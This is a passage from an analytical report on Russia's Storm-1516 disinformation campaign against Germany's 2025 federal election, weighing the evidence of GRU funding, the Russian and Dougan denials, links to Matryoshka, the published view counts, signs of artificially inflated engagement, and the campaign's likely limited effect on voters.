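Dougan's ties to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which the ultranationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin founded and Valery Korovin runs, are well documented. The SGDSN found that Dougan and Korovin had attended many of the same events since at least 2021. Several organisations in Dugin's circle, including the centre, gave the same office in central Moscow as their address, and Dougan had recorded videos there. One of these organisations, the Fidel Castro Foundation, had its website on Dougan's network.

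The evidence that the GRU paid for the work comes mainly from intelligence services. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* reported on documents it had obtained from a European service. According to the SGDSN's summary of the documents, Korovin wrote to Russia's defence ministry in 2019 to propose an internet war against the United States on its own territory. From April 2022 Yuri Khoroshenky sent money to Dougan's bank account, and he regularly met Dougan and Korovin. The documents identify him as an officer of the GRU's Unit 29155, which is better known for sabotage and attempted assassinations.

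On 31 December 2024 the US government imposed sanctions on Korovin and the centre. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the GRU's money helped build and maintain a server for AI tools and a network of at least 100 websites, and paid part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The centre wanted its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its work.

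That fits the newspaper's documents. According to them, Western companies had blocked several of Dougan's sites by early 2024, and he may have turned to the centre and the GRU for help. But both accounts could rest on the same intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The Treasury was writing about the American election, and its findings are relevant to Germany only because the same network later produced the German sites.

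The French analysts tried to check the story. They found a Yuri Khoroshyovsky, with the same patronymic as Khoroshenky, listed as deputy director of the centre in the programme of an October 2022 Moscow conference in which Dougan and Korovin also took part. In leaked Russian data, they found a Yuri Khoroshenky whose address was that of the GRU's headquarters. Journalists had used this address before to identify GRU officers.

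This is suggestive, but the analysts did not treat it as proof. The SGDSN could not confirm the direct involvement of the centre, Khoroshenky or Unit 29155, and VIGINUM calls Khoroshenky only a "potential officer". In *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry had no doubt that Russia created Storm-1516, but described the operation as "reportedly linked" to a network that included people close to the Russian government.

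According to The Ukrainian Week, Bloomberg later reported, citing Ukrainian intelligence research, that Unit 29155 had financed the servers and the AI tools for making videos, and that Khoroshenky had coordinated with a group of hackers. Ukraine's intelligence services may well know a lot about the GRU, but they also have an interest in blaming it.

Prigozhin's old influence network may also have been involved. The SGDSN found that Storm-1516 had twice promoted the network's websites, and thinks this required coordination. At least 17 of the foreign outlets that laundered Storm-1516's stories had previously worked with the network. The GRU could have paid for the servers while Prigozhin's former staff supplied some of the methods and contacts, but the SGDSN considers the exact division of labour uncertain.

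There is strong evidence that people close to the Russian state run Storm-1516 from Russia. The public evidence for GRU funding is reasonably good, though it depends heavily on intelligence that outsiders cannot inspect. Nothing published so far shows that a GRU officer ordered or approved any of the German videos, though the German government may have unpublished evidence of this.

### The denials from Moscow and Dougan

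The Russian embassy, which had not commented in February, responded the same day in December. Nechayev "categorically rejected" any state involvement and called the accusations "unfounded, unjustified, and absurd", according to TASS's *Russian ambassador rejects German accusations of state involvement in cyberattack on DFS* (2025). He described the summons as another unfriendly step meant to stir up anti-Russian feeling. The Star's *Berlin summons Russian ambassador over increase in hybrid attacks* (2025) notes that the Kremlin had already dismissed European allegations of sabotage and hybrid attacks as wholly unsubstantiated.

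The complaint about missing proof has some merit for the part of the case that Berlin kept secret. It does not apply to the published evidence about the servers, the shared office and the payments, which the embassy's statement, as TASS reported it, did not address.

Dougan denies any connection with the German sites or the Russian state. He has attributed some of the network's domains to Mike Jones, another American living in Russia. The SGDSN confirms that the two men once worked together and that Dougan hosted a website for Jones. But they fell out, and Jones has since debunked several of Storm-1516's fakes, which makes him an unlikely operator of its network. Dougan's denial of state ties is also hard to reconcile with his Russian medal, which The Ukrainian Week says was ostensibly for his "fight in the information war".

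### A possible link with Matryoshka

Storm-1516 may also be less distinct from Operation Overload (also known as Matryoshka) than it seemed in early 2025. In August 2026 DW identified more than 180 of Matryoshka's fake posts ahead of that autumn's German state elections. Many made false accusations against little-known local candidates.

DW also reported that the Gnida Project had previously found direct links, in both technology and content, between Storm-1516 and fake media campaigns similar to Matryoshka's. Those links do not necessarily extend to Matryoshka itself. DW does not explain the technical connection, and it says nobody has yet established a definitive link between Matryoshka and the Russian state.

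Smirnova nevertheless considers Matryoshka very probably Russian. She told DW that private companies with digital marketing experience typically run such campaigns for the state. If so, the two operations could share a contractor or some servers without taking orders from the same agency.

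## How far the videos spread and whether they had an effect

Posts promoting the false stories got at least 25 million views before the election, but very few people reacted to them. A view means only that a platform displayed the post. CeMAS and Alliance4Europe found 157 posts on six platforms that spread the twelve items from Storm-1516 and the R-FBI. According to ISD, these posts received only about 9,750 interactions (likes, shares and comments).

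### The published counts

| Material | Period | Views |
|---|---|---|
| 157 posts about the twelve Storm-1516 and R-FBI items | 5 November 2024 – 9 February 2025 | at least 25 million |
| Four TikTok videos with Storm-1516 and R-FBI material | up to February 2025 | 3.9 million |
| 692 Telegram posts linking to Storm-1516's German sites | 4 July 2024 – 23 January 2025 | 4.7 million |
| 3,280 posts on X linking to those sites | 1 July 2024 – 11 February 2025 | no figure |
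| All the influence operations that ISD observed | December 2024 – February 2025 | at least 55 million |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some views twice. In one passage of its report, ISD attributes the 25 million views to X and TikTok alone, but in another it includes Telegram.

The 55 million figure covers Doppelgänger, Operation Overload and RT's German service as well as Storm-1516. It includes visits to websites, and ISD estimated part of it from samples. Storm-1516 and the R-FBI may account for a little under half, but the count for those two starts a month earlier, so their exact share is unknown.

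The Telegram posts appeared in 395 channels and groups, mostly far-right or devoted to conspiracy theories. Smirnova and colleagues found that 228 of the posts, a third, linked to a site carrying the false abuse accusation against Habeck. The site went offline a day after the story began to spread, so some people who clicked may have found nothing there.

No count specific to Storm-1516 goes past 11 February, so the counts cover only the first days of the false story about Merz's health and miss the ballot videos. CeMAS's *Authoritarian Strategies Online* (2025) reports that false claims about the integrity of the election received millions of views before and after the vote. That figure covers many claims about fraud or a cancelled election, so it does not show how many people saw the Leipzig and Hamburg videos.

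### Signs of inflated views

The 157 posts received about one interaction for every 2,600 views. The true number of views per interaction is probably higher, because the interaction count covers all six platforms and the view count covers only two or three. Either most viewers scrolled past without interest, or many of the views did not come from people.

Two comparisons show how unusual this is. Maristany de las Casas (2026), in *An old dog with no new tricks*, describes a Matryoshka post with 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments as a likely case of artificial amplification. That post got one like for about every 270 views, and the Storm-1516 and R-FBI posts are almost ten times as lopsided. By contrast, an AfD politician who shared one of the R-FBI's stories on X got one repost for every 27 views. Smirnova and colleagues point out that X's view counts are unreliable, but that hardly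 explains so large a difference.

There is more direct evidence of inflated view counts for one account that shared Storm-1516 material. Ned Mendez of the firm Four One One analysed the account's figures for ISD and found that its videos gained a steady 1,000 views for every hour they were online. Views from real audiences usually peak early and then fade, and they drop when people are asleep. Other engagement with the account also arrived at fairly regular intervals. Views on Matryoshka's inflated posts instead jump suddenly soon after publication. Maristany de las Casas found one post that went from nine views to 114,600 within minutes.

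The TikTok figures are also doubtful. All four videos came from the Jens Menke account, and one of them had 1.7 million views. Since November the account had mostly posted screen recordings of RT articles, which few people watched. Smirnova and colleagues cite the four videos as evidence that the campaigns had spread beyond their usual circles, but they also ask whether somebody had artificially boosted them. If so, the best evidence that the campaigns reached a wider audience is largely invalid.

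Inflated numbers can still help an operation. They make a story look popular and may lead a platform to recommend it to real people. They can also impress the operation's funders. ISD sees this motive in Doppelgänger, which a private company runs for the Kremlin, but does not attribute it to Storm-1516.

### Views and voters

Even genuine views do not show how many people saw a story, because one person can see the same clip several times or follow several of the Telegram channels that posted the link. Not all the viewers were German voters, since Austrians and Swiss can read German posts and several of the stories also circulated in other languages, including English, Spanish, Turkish and Polish.

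In January, Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, commissioned a telephone survey of 1,002 eligible voters, *Bundestagswahl 2025* (2025), which gives some evidence of where voters looked for political news. Among people who followed the election through social networks or messaging services, 56 percent used Facebook, 35 percent X, 3 percent Telegram and 1 percent TikTok. Telegram and TikTok, which had the most impressive figures for individual stories, were therefore marginal sources of election news. But respondents reported where they went for information, and TikTok users can come across political videos without looking for them.

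### Sharing by AfD accounts

Smirnova and colleagues found two cases in which AfD accounts shared the campaigns' material. They attribute both stories to the R-FBI, but ISD attributes one of them to Storm-1516.

Stephan Protschka, an AfD member of the Bundestag, posted one of the false stories on Facebook, X and Telegram. It claimed that the Greens and Ukraine had recruited saboteurs in Germany to commit crimes that would be blamed on the AfD. By 9 February his X post had 5,400 views and 201 reposts, and his Telegram post had 498 views. Facebook users, including three of the party's district associations, had shared his post there 230 times. These are small numbers for a national politician, but his posts gave the story a politician's endorsement, which an anonymous account could not provide.

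In the other case, an X account in the name of the AfD in Hamburg's Mitte district shared a video urging voters to remember on election day how much aid the government had given Ukraine. The post had 391 views on 9 February, but ISD's later report gives the video 2.6 million. ISD does not explain the increase. A large account might have reposted the video, or somebody might have inflated the count, but ISD gives no number of likes or reposts that would help to tell which.

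The sources also disagree about whose account it was. Smirnova and colleagues call it the official account of the party's "district faction", while ISD says the party's website lists a different account for the local chapter. Both could be right, because a party's group in a district assembly is separate from its local chapter. ISD's finding therefore casts doubt on the account but does not prove it was fake.

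Neither case shows that the people sharing the material knew where it came from, or that AfD politicians spread the videos about Habeck's supposed abuse or Merz's health.

According to ISD, the most notable example of a false story reaching the wider public came from a different Russian operation. In December 2024, vandals filled car exhaust pipes with construction foam and left stickers promoting Habeck. *Bild*, one of Germany's largest newspapers, blamed climate activists, and other outlets carried the story. The story went unchallenged for several days before German domestic intelligence linked the vandalism to Russia. ISD reports no case of a major German outlet accepting a Storm-1516 video as genuine. The lack of reported cases is probably a better measure of the videos' limited reach than any of the view counts.

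### The platforms' response

ISD concluded that the mainstream platforms failed to act on content that researchers had reported, though it acknowledged that its data was limited. There was at least one exception, the account with the steady 1,000 views an hour, which disappeared after members of ISD's research group reported it. ISD found Bluesky, a smaller network, more active.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, including foreign interference. Smirnova and colleagues suggested the simple step of tracking links to the fake sites and deleting the false stories. The platforms had a list of the domains from 23 January, when CORRECTIV published it. Blocking those domains would have made the reserve of unused sites much less useful, but it would not have stopped videos uploaded directly to TikTok or X, and the operators could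 have registered more sites.

### Judgements about the effect

On 13 February Recorded Future judged that Russian operations had "very likely not meaningfully altered voter behavior or public opinion". It based this judgment mainly on low engagement, and noted that assessments of earlier German elections had reached similar conclusions. The company uses "very likely" as US intelligence agencies do, to mean a probability of 80 to 95 percent.

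Recorded Future's judgement, however, covers five operations together. It describes Doppelgänger's minimal views and Operation Overload's failure to engage the public, but gives no such figures for Storm-1516. The low number of interactions that ISD later reported supports Recorded Future's conclusion. A more serious limitation is that Recorded Future made its judgement four or five days before the Leipzig video appeared. It expected Storm-1516 to step up its efforts just before the vote, and warned that a single fake could suddenly reach a wide audience, as an Operation Overload video about the American aid agency USAID had just done.

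On 21 February, after the ballot videos had appeared, the Interior Ministry said the campaign had not reached many people. The videos were still circulating at the time, and ISD repeats the ministry's view without citing any figures. The ministry may have had better information than outsiders, but it also had a reason to reassure voters two days before the election. Even an accurate estimate of reach would not show how the videos affected the people who saw them.

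ISD agrees that the short-term impact often looks modest, but it worries more about the long term. It argues that the same stories return from one election to the next, and that this repetition gradually reduces trust in democratic institutions even when few people believe a story at first.

It is plausible that repeating the same narratives from one election to the next reduced trust, particularly when they alleged electoral fraud. ISD compared 100 public reports on the elections of 2017, 2021 and 2025 and found some evidence of repetition, but also found that the leading narratives of 2025 differed from those of the earlier elections. Showing that repetition reduced trust would require evidence about the same voters over several years. Without it, a slow effect is hard to distinguish from no effect, because the two would look much the same in a single campaign.

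### What surveys and the result can show

Surveys before the election found widespread fear of disinformation. In a Bitkom survey, 88 percent of voters thought foreign governments or other foreign actors were trying to influence the election through social media. These voters most often named Russia (45 percent) and the United States (42 percent).

In a survey by the polling firm forsa the same month, 73 percent of respondents were worried that disinformation campaigns could affect the result, according to Deutsche Telekom Stiftung's *Desinformation im Bundestagswahlkampf* (2025). In another forsa survey, described in heise online's *Forsa survey*, 78 percent of internet users thought disinformation could influence elections.

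These answers measure expectations, not exposure or belief. Bitkom came closest to measuring exposure when it asked whether people had already encountered false reports about the election, and 26 percent said they had. But it did not ask about Storm-1516's stories, and people who believed a false report would not have counted it. Respondents also seem to have worried more about other people than themselves. 78 percent thought social media strengthened populist parties, but 80 percent said politicians' presence there had little or no influence on their own vote.

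In January, weeks before the ballot videos appeared, 48 percent of respondents to a Bitkom survey were worried that somebody might manipulate the result during the count. The videos cannot have caused that fear, though they may have benefited from it. To find out whether the videos increased it, researchers would have had to ask the same people again after the election and compare those who had seen the videos with those who had not.

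The election result also does not show whether the videos had an effect. The AfD won 20.8 percent of the vote, about twice its 2021 share, but it was already polling at about 20 percent before the ballot videos appeared. Migration, the economy, several attacks by foreigners and Elon Musk's support for the party could all have affected its vote. Merz won, but he might have won by more without the smears against him. Turnout was 82.5 percent, but that figure does not show whether a few people stayed home because they thought the count was rigged.

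The videos are unlikely to have had a large effect on the vote, because few people reacted to the posts and the established media seldom picked them up. A small effect is impossible to rule out, since a shift of a fraction of a percentage point would fall within the margin of error of any ordinary poll.

### Whether exposing the videos helped

Recorded Future says that tracking and exposing the operations reduced their impact. This is an informed opinion, because it does not compare stories that fact-checkers exposed early with ones they missed. Exposure did not stop Storm-1516, whose operators kept using sites from the published list.

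Recorded Future acknowledges that journalists may also spread a fake to people who would otherwise never have seen it if they dwell on its content and say little about the methods behind it. Maristany de las Casas thinks Matryoshka seeks headlines that exaggerate its influence, and that its direct reach is small unless the media or others amplify it. Storm-1516 depends less on journalists, but news of the Leipzig and Hamburg videos still spread worldwide after the German government warned about them.

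Publicizing the fake ballot videos was probably justified, because they were already circulating, the vote was days away, and officials had evidence that people could check for themselves. The case for repeating the abuse accusation against Habeck was weaker, because fact-checkers had so little evidence to refute it. It was safer to report on the site and the people behind it, and to describe the accusation only briefly.
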